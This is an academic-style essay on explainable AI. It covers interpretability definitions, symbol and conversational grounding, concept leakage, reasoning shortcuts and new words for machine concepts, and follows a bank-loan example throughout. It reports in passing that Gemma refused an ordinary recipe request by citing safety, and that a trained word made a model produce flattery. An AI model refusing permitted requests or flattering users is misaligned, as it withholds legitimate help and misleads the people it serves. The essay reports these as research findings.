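Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, because we only need some *h* and some τ that make the diagram commute. Trivial choices are easy to find. We could translate both "refuse" and "approve" as "the bank has decided", so that everyone predicts the output correctly every time. Requiring a sound translation excludes this, because "decided" applies to more cases than "refuse" does. We could also choose a user who reasons exactly as the model does and translate nothing. Naming the user in advance excludes this. Calling a model interpretable without specifying a user is therefore almost uninformative. A network whose concepts match no human term would be interpretable in principle, but not for any human.

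Barbiero and colleagues present the diagram as the formal version of an earlier idea, that a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results "correctly and efficiently", but nothing in the equation corresponds to "efficiently". Someone with a printout of a network's weights could reproduce its output by hand after years of arithmetic, and the two routes through the diagram would still agree. The later requirements of fewer variables and a familiar structure help, but how few and how familiar depends on facts about people that the mathematics doesn't include.

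The diagram also doesn't reveal the auditor's mistaken belief that the bank's program adds up points. The two papers from 2025 address this by distinguishing *semantic transparency*, which concerns the variables, from *functional transparency*, which concerns the formula and its parameters. For functional transparency, a person should be able to change the formula and still predict the result. In their example, someone who understands the formula for a bell curve can say what happens if 2π becomes 3π. The auditor would fail this test because he would expect that the bank could raise its threshold from one point to two and so refuse only applicants with both problems, when the program has no threshold.

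The four symmetries are less suited to catching his mistake. In that framework, a model is a table of how likely each output is for each input, so two programs with the same table are the same model. Structural invariance doesn't distinguish a points system from the OR rule either, because both can be written as weighted sums with a threshold. One could also check the running total as a further concept, but only after suspecting that it matters.

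I think the assumption about the user is the most serious limitation for anyone who thinks of explanation as social. Barbiero and colleagues represent a user by a class of mental models whose properties "are assumed to be given". A model is interpretable if a matching mental model exists in that class, so the researcher in the referral example meets the condition before anyone has told her what the bank does. This is a sensible definition of what she *could* understand, and designers who know their customers can use it to choose a suitable kind of model. But it doesn't cover whether she understands the model now or what an explainer should say to her.

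In the thermostat example, Donald begins with no idea how the wheel works, forms a hypothesis, tests it and ends up with a mental model that fits. The equation and the diagram describe only the end of this process. Chakraborti and colleagues' framework for correcting a person's model does represent a change in what the person believes, but it deals much less with whether the person and the planner mean the same things by their terms.

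The framework does allow some interaction. In a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates concepts such as "high debt" and then decides from those alone, a loan officer can correct a wrong estimate and see the decision change. He can also set the debt to "not high" to see what the model would have decided. This gives him something like a conversation with the model about one case, but only he can specify what the terms mean. The definitions don't include an explainer who notices that the officer has misunderstood, or a customer with a right to object.

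When the two routes disagree, the bank could make them agree by no longer counting mortgages as high debt, by writing "total borrowing, including your home loan" in its letters, or by persuading the applicant to use the word "debt" as the bank does. All three changes would repair the diagram equally well, but only the first might get her a loan.

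## Grounding as tying an explanation's words to things

The disagreement over whether a mortgage counts as "high debt" is a problem of grounding, a word researchers use for at least four different relations. Here it means *symbol grounding*, the connection between a word or symbol and the things it stands for. The bank's program and the applicant connect "high debt" with different groups of borrowers.

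In a theory associated with the psychologist Herbert Clark, *conversational grounding* is what speakers do to establish that they have understood each other well enough. For example, the applicant might ask whether her mortgage counts as debt, and the loan officer might say yes. But people can agree that they have understood each other and still mean different things by "debt".

Developers often call a chatbot's answer grounded if the documents it retrieved support the answer, and some researchers call an explanation grounded if it rests on a model's internal computations. Both uses concern evidence. For example, a bank's records support the sentence "You missed two payments" if they show two missed payments, whatever the applicant takes "missed" to mean. Grounding in a model's computations is close to faithfulness.

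In philosophy, grounding is a relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. If the bank counts any debt above €20,000 as high, the applicant's debt is high in virtue of her owing €40,000. Owing that sum is what her having a high debt consists in, rather than a cause of it. The relation would hold even if nobody had a word for high debt.

### Harnad's problem and the refusal letter

In 1990, Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem for programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. He asked how the meanings of the symbols could be intrinsic to such a program and not just "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more Chinese words that the learner must also look up. According to *Symbol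 Emergence in Robotics* (2015), Harnad called this a merry-go-round.

Harnad thought that some symbols must get their meaning from perception. In his proposal, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises, a system first learns to tell things apart and identify them from sensory input. This grounds a set of elementary symbols, which the system can combine to form the rest. For instance, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a striped horse".

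Philosophers still disagree about whether a machine's symbols can have intrinsic meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) contrasts Harnad, who was hopeful, with John Searle, who criticized neural networks as well as rule-following programs. The roboticist Luc Steels later declared the problem solved. Harnad asked for intrinsic meaning, but an explanation needs less. Drivers can rely on a fuel gauge because its needle moves with the amount of petrol in the tank, even though the needle has no meaning of its own. Similarly, a variable's name can inform a customer as long as the variable behaves as the name leads her to expect.

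The bank's program might have a variable named "unstable finances", which is on whenever debt is high or income is low. The bank might then write, "We refused your loan because of unstable finances." The applicant has earned the same small salary for six years. To her, "unstable" describes an income that goes up and down, so she may think the bank has confused her with somebody else. A freelancer who received the same letter might look for a salaried job, which would not help if it paid no more and he kept his debts.

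A glossary that defined unstable finances as "insufficient financial resilience" would only replace one phrase with another, as in Harnad's merry-go-round. A figure or a few example borrowers would be more useful. The applicant is better off than the reader of the Chinese dictionary because most of her words are already connected with her experience. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) locates the meaning of many words in such connections. But "unstable finances" refers to one group of people for her and a different group in the program.

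### When a name means the same to both

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a formal condition for avoiding this. In its setup, a person and a machine observe the same inputs. The person describes each input using concepts she has names for, such as debt and income. The machine turns the input into numerical variables, which mean nothing to her until she can connect them with her concepts. The person and the machine are *aligned* if a name can be moved from one of her concepts to one of the machine's variables without changing the name's meaning.

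To illustrate this, Marconato and colleagues imagine giving the person a set of knobs, one for each of her concepts, and a display of the machine's variables. She turns the debt knob, which changes an applicant's debt and nothing else. If one variable responds, and in a way she can follow, she can call it "debt". Each machine variable *M*ⱼ that appears in an explanation must therefore have the form

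*M*ⱼ = μⱼ(*H*ᵢ, *N*ⱼ),

where *H*ᵢ is a single concept of hers, *N*ⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is the rule that connects them. This rule has to meet two conditions:

- D1: As long as *H*ᵢ stays the same, changing her other concepts does not affect *M*ⱼ.
- D2: As *H*ᵢ increases, *M*ⱼ always goes up on average, or always goes down.

Take a person whose concepts are total debt and monthly income, both in thousands of euros. The bank's engineers want to give the name "debt" to one of three variables, whose values for four applicants are:

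| Debt | Income | A: debt ÷ 10 | B: debt − 10 × income | C: distance of debt from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

Variable A meets both conditions. It rises steadily with debt, and the last two rows show that a higher income doesn't change it. The change of scale doesn't matter, and neither would adding a second copy of the variable in another currency.

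Variable B fails D1, because it falls from 20 to 10 in the last two rows although the debt is the same. If the bank told the applicant that her "debt score" was 20, she would not guess that a better-paid job would lower it. Variable C meets D1, since only debt affects it, but it fails D2, because it has the same value for someone who owes nothing and someone who owes €40,000. A bank might use such a variable, because people who have never borrowed have no record of repaying. But if the applicant took it for her debt, she would be puzzled to see it fall while she paid off the first €20,000 and then rise again.

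Changing individual concepts can separate two terms that happen to apply to the same people in the bank's files, which a test of concept closure on those files could not do. Alignment also makes it easier to match names to variables. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, matching them to unaligned variables might take up to 2²⁰ (about a million) examples, whereas one change to each concept is enough if the variables are aligned.

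Some concepts don't change independently. People know that heating a piece of metal can change its colour, so changing the variable for temperature should also affect the variable for colour. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such cases, and to groups of concepts that a machine may mix together. For example, one observer might describe an object's position by its distance across and up, and another by an angle and a distance. The definition allows such mixing only if the person can follow it, and Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what a person can follow would require user studies.

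The condition applies to each person separately. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", while her patient may not understand it. Developers often train concepts on examples from general datasets, so a variable can match its training examples perfectly and still not match what a particular customer means by its name.

Alignment is also separate from faithfulness. Even if the applicant and the bank meant the same thing by "unstable job history", it would still be a false reason for refusing her application.

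### Concepts that carry extra information

The named concepts in a concept bottleneck model may not account for the whole decision, although they seem to because the model decides from them alone. Information can bypass the concepts, as in the earlier case of applicants' postcodes, or leak into the model's estimates of them, so that the estimates contain more information than the concepts' names suggest.

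Leakage into the estimates is easy to overlook because an estimate is usually a number rather than a yes or no. A model might give 0.91 for "high debt" to applicants from one postcode and 0.93 to those from another. A loan officer would read both as "high debt", but the part of the model that makes the decision could use the difference.

Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network to recognise the shape and size of simple white figures in the centre of a picture, then moved the figures towards two opposite corners. The variables for shape and size should contain no information about position, yet they could be used to predict the nearer corner better than chance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which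 raises its score for the correct category, "male".

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the outcome with the measure of information that Jung and Nardelli used. Write *C* for the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* for the model's estimate of it and *Y* for the outcome. There is task leakage if

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*),

so that the estimate provides more information about the outcome than the concept itself does. If knowing the model's estimate of an applicant's debt helps to predict a refusal better than knowing her actual debt score, the estimate must contain something else.

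*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept-based model. It also measured leakage between concepts, which is how much more information the estimates of two concepts carry about each other than their true values do.

| Model | Leakage about the outcome | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
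| Probabilistic version (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

A score of zero means no extra information. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers, leaked almost twice as much as the ordinary one. This fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to increase leakage. But the scores come from a single training run, so the order of the first three models could be partly due to chance.

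ECBM's near-perfect result, a score close to zero, is misleading for someone who wants an explanation. ECBM scored this well because it predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its predictions, though they may mean just what their names suggest.

One test for leakage is to give the model only the concepts that should be irrelevant and see whether it can still predict the outcome. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed another measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and tested it mainly on synthetic data. They found that its stability depended on the type of classifier they used to estimate it.

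Rounding every estimate to yes or no leaves much less room for hidden information, but some can remain. For example, a model could still output "high debt" more often for borderline applicants from certain postcodes.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

In the previous example, a programmer had swapped the labels "high debt" and "low income" by mistake. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary training can also produce this kind of error, called a reasoning shortcut, in which wrong concepts lead to right answers. The paper studies systems in which a neural network recognises concepts in the raw input and fixed rules then derive an answer from them. Developers usually train such a system on correct answers alone, because labelling the concepts is expensive.

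In their simplest example, a network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. The training data consist of two sums: a picture of 4 and a picture of 5 make 9, and a picture of 3 and a picture of 2 make 5. The network could read all four digits correctly. But it could also read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Since

3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5,

it would get both answers right while misreading every digit. Shown a 4 and a 2, it would then answer 3 + 4 = 7.

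Further sums would expose this error, but some rules hide errors however much data there is. In another of their examples, a self-driving car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If it mistakes pedestrians for red lights, it still stops every time, but if asked why it stopped for a pedestrian, it would report a red light that isn't there. The mistake becomes dangerous when a new rule allows the car to drive on in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians, because it would drive towards the people it has taken for red lights.

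A rule change at the bank could have a similar effect. If the bank began accepting guarantors for people with low incomes but not for people with high debts, the program with the mixed-up labels would do the opposite.

Developers can't easily rule out shortcuts by studying the rules either. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. The same is true of finding the smallest repair. Even where the rules exclude simple confusions between concepts, the system may rotate the labels of three or more. Labelling some concepts directly is a simpler remedy, but Marconato, Morettin and colleagues regard finding an effective method without large labelling costs as an open problem.

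### Labels for patterns inside language models

In a concept bottleneck model, the developers usually choose the names first and then train the variables to fit. Researchers who study language models often find a pattern of internal activity first and then look for a name. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity correlated well with whether a text was positive or negative, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, consider this label reasonable at first glance, but they expect the unit to differ from human sentiment in systematic ways. They would call it "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind readers that nobody has yet established what those differences are.

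They argue more generally that people need new words for machine concepts. For example, AlphaGo surprised top Go players with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people have no concept of. A word for that pattern would be shorter than a full description, and people could combine it with other words, as they combine "house" and "boat".

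One objection is that a long description in existing words could serve in place of a new word. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to describe one each time. This is a good argument that new words are useful, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their title. They also acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. Someone who knows only that a machine concept is named "sentiment-M" has a word that isn't tied to anything, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone.

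Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. They taught Google's Gemma a word for answers that Gemma would rate highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe, citing safety. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference. But the refusal is informative because few people would expect a refusal to be the opposite of a good recipe.

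Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a way to check whether a description of such a word is accurate. They trained a new word to produce a certain kind of answer, asked the model what the word meant, and then replaced the word with the model's description. An accurate description should have the same effect as the word. A score of 0% means that the model answered as usual, and 100% means that its answers matched the training examples. For one-sentence answers, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% corresponds to about two sentences.

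| What the new word produces | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average for all seven words | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions were often good, but the one for frequent use of "like" missed most of what the word did. Single-word labels were much worse on average, which suggests that summing up a pattern in a word or two is risky. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers trained these words into one small model rather than finding patterns already there.

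A label can also pass a test of whether it affects the model as it should and still fail to inform a reader. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When asked for "a lack answer", Gemma reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4, so the connection between "lack" and brevity was not peculiar to Gemma, but a person would be unlikely to guess it.

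### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good way to test whether people can learn concepts developed by a machine, because the best programs play better than any human. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded these concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers managed only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, but the lower accuracy doesn't show what those concepts would be.

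Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went further and tried to teach such concepts. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human supervision by playing against itself. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal values, and searched for directions that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. To select concepts worth teaching, they checked whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, and whether the concept went beyond what appears in human games.

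Their four participants were all grandmasters who had won a world championship title in classical, blitz or women's chess. The study had three phases:

1. The grandmasters looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts.
2. They saw AlphaZero's solutions to those positions.
3. They tried to solve new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four grandmasters did better in the third phase than in the first, which suggests that the best human players can learn at least some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. But four people is a very small sample, and they may have improved by getting used to AlphaZero's style of play rather than by learning a concept. Even a grandmaster who chooses the same moves as AlphaZero may be using a different concept that leads to the same moves.

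The grandmasters learned the concept from positions and moves, without needing a name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's proposal would add a name afterwards so that players could discuss the concept. The name would be grounded for people who had seen the positions, but everyone else would still need the examples.

### Whether shared meaning is enough for understanding

People don't always need shared words to understand an explanation, because it can consist of examples. A refused applicant could learn much of the bank's rule from a list of approved and refused applications. Once the explanation relies on words, shared meaning is necessary, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Marconato, Passerini and Teso point out that people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean, and that only the terms in the explanation have to match. If a model sorts apples by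 ripeness, for example, its user has to know which colors the model classifies as red, but not which it classifies as blue.

A person can fail to understand an explanation even when its terms are grounded. Suppose another bank looks only at revolving credit, such as card balances and overdrafts. The applicant has learned to sort any list of debts into revolving and other credit exactly as the bank does, so the term means the same to her as it does in the bank's model. If the bank writes, "We refused you because of your revolving credit," she may still not know how that credit affects the decision, including how much is too much and whether the bank would have approved her if she had moved her card balance to a fixed loan. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that inattention, confusion or information overload can also lead people to misread an explanation whose terms they share.

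The reverse can be harder to notice. A model might have a variable named "financial resilience" that reflects whatever helped predict missed payments, including postcodes. If the bank tells the applicant that her resilience is low and defines it as the ability to cope with unexpected costs, she can repeat the definition, explain it to her partner and correctly predict that the bank would lend to someone with a high score. She seems to understand, and she would pass any test that supplied the scores.

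However, she could not reliably tell from two people's bank statements which of them the model would score as less resilient. She has learned how the bank's terms relate to one another, but not what "resilient" applies to. If asked whether her sister, who rents and has no savings, is resilient, she would probably say no, but the model might score her sister as highly resilient if she lives in a favourable postcode. Comparing the two answers would expose the misunderstanding, but nobody asks her such a question when the explanation is a letter.

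## Grounding as reaching shared understanding in conversation

If a loan officer tells a customer in person that her "financial resilience" is low, the officer can check that she understands the term by asking whether she thinks her sister is resilient, and correct her if she has misunderstood. This is conversational grounding, the subject of Herbert Clark's theory.

### How a remark becomes common ground

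Two people's *common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and believe they share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people add to it as they talk. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "Have a car?", he says "Yeah", and she says "No". He uttered the question at the start, but only succeeded in asking it once she had checked what he meant.

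Every contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the *presentation* phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the *acceptance* phase, the listener gives evidence that she believes she understands it. She may fail to notice that anyone spoke, notice but not catch the words, or catch the words and misunderstand them. Clark and Brennan illustrate misunderstanding with a Marx Brothers joke in which Groucho says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where.

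Clark and Brennan argue that people ordinarily look for positive evidence that a listener has understood. A speaker who assumed understanding unless the listener objected would often have little justification for believing it. Clark and Brennan describe three common kinds of positive evidence. Suppose the bank's chat program has told the refused applicant that her debt is high, that her income is low and that either is enough for a refusal.

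| Evidence | What the applicant might do | What she might still have wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Stay in the chat and keep reading | Almost anything |
| Acknowledgement | Type "OK" | Which loans the bank counts as debt |
| Relevant next turn | Ask whether paying off her credit card would be enough | Anything the question doesn't touch on, such as her income |

Some evidence of understanding doesn't need a separate reply. Otherwise, an "OK" would need its own acceptance, which would need another, and so on. By asking about her card, the applicant shows how she understood the answer and also moves the conversation on.

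The parties need only mutually believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which can fall short of perfect understanding. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of a man arranging to meet someone. He will want stronger evidence that the other person has understood if he hates being stood up. Similarly, an applicant who is just curious may only need to know that she was refused because of her debt and income. If she is about to sell her flat to clear her mortgage, she and the bank should make sure they agree on the figures.

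### How much an explainer should say

Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Under his maxim of manner, they should, among other things, be brief. In *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) use Grice's maxims to predict that good explanations give just enough causal detail, bring out the relevant contrast and avoid unnecessary jargon. The scores of ½ and ½ satisfy the maxim of manner but not the maxim of quantity.

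To follow these maxims, a speaker has to know what the listener needs. Clark and Brennan object that speakers often run out of time, make mistakes or know too little about the listener to find the right words at once. One speaker trying to identify an abstract figure for a partner called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" The questioning tone invited the partner to accept the description or offer a better one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that people repair, expand or replace a phrase until both accept it. They concluded that speakers and listeners try to minimise their joint effort, not just the speaker's.

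This gives a bank a reason to start with a short explanation. Suppose that a full one takes five minutes to read, while a short one takes one minute but leaves a quarter of applicants needing another four minutes to clear something up. The short version then takes an average of

1 + ¼ × 4 = 2 minutes.

But this works only if the applicants who need help notice it. Since people tend to overestimate their understanding, some will leave after the first minute with a false belief. The system may therefore have to ask questions even when the applicant seems satisfied.

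In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton proposed that an explanation is a conversation. According to *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, he held that explaining requires an exchange between people, which distinguishes it from attributing an event to its causes. This definition is too strict, because people also learn from explanations in letters. The same paper adds that the explainee ultimately decides whether an explanation is sound or sufficient. She can judge whether it is sufficient for her purposes, but its soundness also depends on the model, which she usually can't inspect.

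### The applicant talks to the bank's system

Suppose the refused applicant owes €35,000 on her mortgage and €5,000 on a credit card. The bank counts both as debt and calls any total above €20,000 high. To her, "debt" means only what she owes on cards. Her income is also too low.

She opens a chat and asks why the bank refused her. The system replies that her debt is high and her income is low, and that either one alone is enough for a refusal. This reply is a relevant next turn, so it gives her evidence that the system has understood her question. It is also a new presentation, which she has not yet accepted.

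She types "OK". If the system only checked for complaints, it would end the chat here, and she would pay off her card. Instead, it asks which debt she would pay off first. She says the card, since it is her only debt. Her answer shows that, although she read every word correctly, she misunderstood what the bank means by "debt".

The system then explains that it also counts her mortgage, which brings her total debt to €40,000. She replies that paying off the card would still leave her owing €35,000, which is too much. This is much better evidence of understanding than "OK", because she has used the bank's definition to work out something the system had not told her. But she hasn't mentioned her income, so the system asks what else would have to change, and she answers that she would have to earn more.

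Whether they can stop here depends on what she wants to do. She knows enough to complain that the bank shouldn't count mortgages, but to plan a new application she also needs to know how much more she has to earn.

Symbol grounding concerns whether "debt" stands for the same things in the bank's program and in the applicant's mind. The chat adds a way to find a difference and work around it. The system only had to ask a question whose answer depended on what she counted as debt; it did not need to identify the mortgage as a problem beforehand. She and the system can also agree on a new term, such as "total borrowing", for the rest of the conversation without changing how either normally uses "debt".

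The chat also lets both sides check the claim that the applicant understood. The bank can point to the sum she worked out, and she can see whether the system agreed with it. Either can reopen the question if a later remark suggests otherwise.

### From conversation theory to explanation protocols

*A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) derives rules for such conversations from 398 real explanation dialogues, taken from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and supreme court transcripts. The title refers to another kind of grounding, the paper's method of *grounded theory*, in which researchers label pieces of data and build a theory from the labels.

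In their protocol, the explainer can respond to a question by explaining or asking for clarification. The explainee can then affirm the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute what the explainer said. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, and the two return to the explanation when the argument ends. Arguments were common in most of the conversations between people but rare in those between people and chatbots.

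To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes, with the help of a program that predicted the opponent's plans from their moves and gaze. A hidden researcher put the predictions into words. In one dialogue, the program predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston, and the player objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The researcher replied that the player was right, because the opponent was now looking at El Paso.

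The protocol fitted 96 of the 101 dialogues. In the other five, moves overlapped in ways that it did not allow, such as a player starting an argument before the previous exchange had finished. The hidden researcher also followed the protocol and so determined half of each conversation, which makes the fit weaker evidence for it. The researchers also did not test whether players understood the predictions. The philosopher Douglas Walton had proposed that an explanation should include an *examination*, a stage that tests whether it succeeded. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their data and treated the explainee's affirmation as the equivalent, so the applicant's "OK" would have counted as a successful examination.

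*Providing personalized Explanations* (2023) has a similar weakness in a more formal setting. Its explainer starts with a set of possibilities about what the explainee can justify, and the explainee reports which parts of an explanation she understands. If she reports understanding a conclusion, the explainer infers that she can also justify the premises and steps that lead to it, and discards every possibility in which she can't. If the applicant clicked "understood" beside "so your debt is high", the system would rule out the misunderstanding she actually had.

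### Building the understanding together

In 2021, Katharina Rohlfing's group criticised earlier work on explainable AI on three grounds. First, researchers treat an explanation as complete if it describes a system accurately, regardless of who receives it. Second, personalised explanations typically rely on a description of the explainee from before the conversation, such as her level of expertise, but her understanding changes as she talks. Third, researchers assume that what needs explaining is fixed in advance, although people often discover what they want to know during the conversation.

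Their example is a job seeker to whom an algorithm recommends an unusual combination of further training. He might want the reasons so he can challenge them, or advice on what to do next. Once he has learned something about the new profession, he may have questions he couldn't have asked at the start.

They propose that explainer and explainee build the understanding together through *monitoring* and *scaffolding*. Monitoring means watching for signs of what the other person has understood. Scaffolding is temporary help that lets someone do a little more than they could manage alone. Write *C*(*t*) for the explainee's understanding at time *t*. The explainer can't observe it, so he forms an estimate, *M*(*C*(*t*)), and compares this with his goal for her understanding, *G*(*t*). He then tries to close the gap,

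Δ(*G*(*t*), *M*(*C*(*t*))).

When the applicant types "OK", a system that takes this at face value estimates that she has understood and finds no gap. Her remark about the card lowers the estimate, so the system now finds a gap, even though her understanding hasn't changed. If she then says that she wants to complain, the goal changes too. Rohlfing's group leaves open how a system should measure the gap or infer understanding from a person's signals, which are the difficult parts.

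In a 2004 experiment by Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, one person instructed another in building Lego models. Pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could, which is some evidence that monitoring matters. The builder's mistakes were visible, but an applicant's false belief about a credit model may stay hidden until they next apply for credit.

Rohlfing's group also emphasises that conversations follow established social practices. For example, a customer expects a bank to give reasons, and may not feel entitled to question them. Keenan and Sokol agree that explainees should help steer explanations, but warn that an interactive interface may give them only an illusion of agency. If the applicant can enlarge and rearrange a chart of feature scores but can't ask whether her mortgage counts, the interaction barely helps her.

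### Choosing what the other person doesn't know

A system that repeatedly explains itself to the same person can use their past interactions to decide what to mention. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) propose that it select whatever the person is least likely to know or accept. They call the knowledge and beliefs that two parties do not share their *uncommon ground*.

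In their example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio, and its owner asks why. She already knows that the cake has to stay cool, but she might not know that it is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is colder than the hallway, where she expected to find the cake. The robot could give its last step of reasoning or its most specific rule, but neither would necessarily tell her what she doesn't know.

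It therefore records how much support each fact and rule has from earlier interactions. A fact has strong support if the owner told the robot about it, and somewhat less if the robot knows she has noticed it. A rule has a little support if the robot has acted on it before and she didn't object. In the example, only the outside temperature has no support, so the robot mentions it.

Frameworks that correct a person's model of a plan generally start with a description of her beliefs, while Spillner and colleagues estimate them from experience. In the loan example, the system would recognise that the applicant entered both balances herself but that nobody had told her mortgages count as debt. It could then begin with the mortgage and skip most of the chat.

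But a lack of objections is weak support, for the reason Clark and Brennan gave. The applicant may have misunderstood when an earlier letter mentioned her "debt", and so said nothing. Spillner and colleagues also acknowledge that several facts may lack support and that people change their minds. They have not yet tested the model on users.

### Language models as explainers

Language models can rephrase an answer, respond to follow-up questions and ask questions themselves. In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed that people use these abilities to learn about the models. In *agentic interpretability*, a language model talks with a user, infers what she believes about it, and uses this to help her understand it better. Kim and colleagues accept that the method is less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the model might be deceptive. The method is also hard to evaluate, because the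 user's replies are part of it.

One obstacle to shared understanding is memory. Sievers notes in *Memory for cognitive agents* that language models do not by themselves store earlier conversations, which prevents them from building common ground with a person. Developers now add memory systems, but *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) observes that these store facts about the user, such as her preferences and life events. In tests of long-term memory, answers are likewise scored by what the user said or wants. An assistant might therefore remember that the applicant has a mortgage and likes short answers, but not that the two of them agreed last week to count the mortgage as debt.

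*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that comes closer to what is needed. It keeps a model of what a user knows, adapts the level of detail and refers back to concepts she has already acquired. Such a system would still have to distinguish what it has explained to her from what she has shown she understands.

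*What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) starts from a real case of poor explanation. In 2020, the Swedish public employment service introduced a tool that predicts whether a job seeker will find work within six months and recommends what support to give. It lists ten factors that influenced each assessment, such as the person's city of residence, but doesn't explain how they contributed. One caseworker said that it was sometimes impossible to understand what "tilts the scale".

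Berman studied how people explain medical judgements and AI-assisted personality assessments, and rewrote their conversations as dialogues between a person and an AI, to find out what a better system would need to do. People often left a premise out of their arguments. For example, "We refused you because your debt is high" leaves the listener to supply the premise that high debt leads to refusal. Berman developed a method for generating such arguments from generalised linear models, which base their predictions on weighted sums of inputs. Under the method's assumptions, the conclusions that an argument invites the listener to draw are true of the model.

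In a design workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found these explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. This is better evidence than satisfaction ratings alone, but the workshop didn't test whole conversations. Berman's dialogue framework also covers questions that rest on a false assumption and questions the system can't answer. If the applicant asked why the bank had held her age against her when it hadn't, the system should tell her so, because supplying a reason would mislead her.

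Meske and colleagues want generative AI to be an "explanatory partner" that helps people understand a subject, not just an algorithm. They report that healthcare professionals consistently preferred explanations that took account of their context over technical ones. Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher, so people may feel freer to ask a machine for help.

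People's preferences and the number of questions they ask don't show that they learn more from conversation. A direct test would give two groups the same facts about a model, one through conversation and the other in writing, and have both predict its decisions in new cases. Researchers would also have to record how long each group spent, since a conversation might work better only because it takes longer.

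### When explanations pass from person to person

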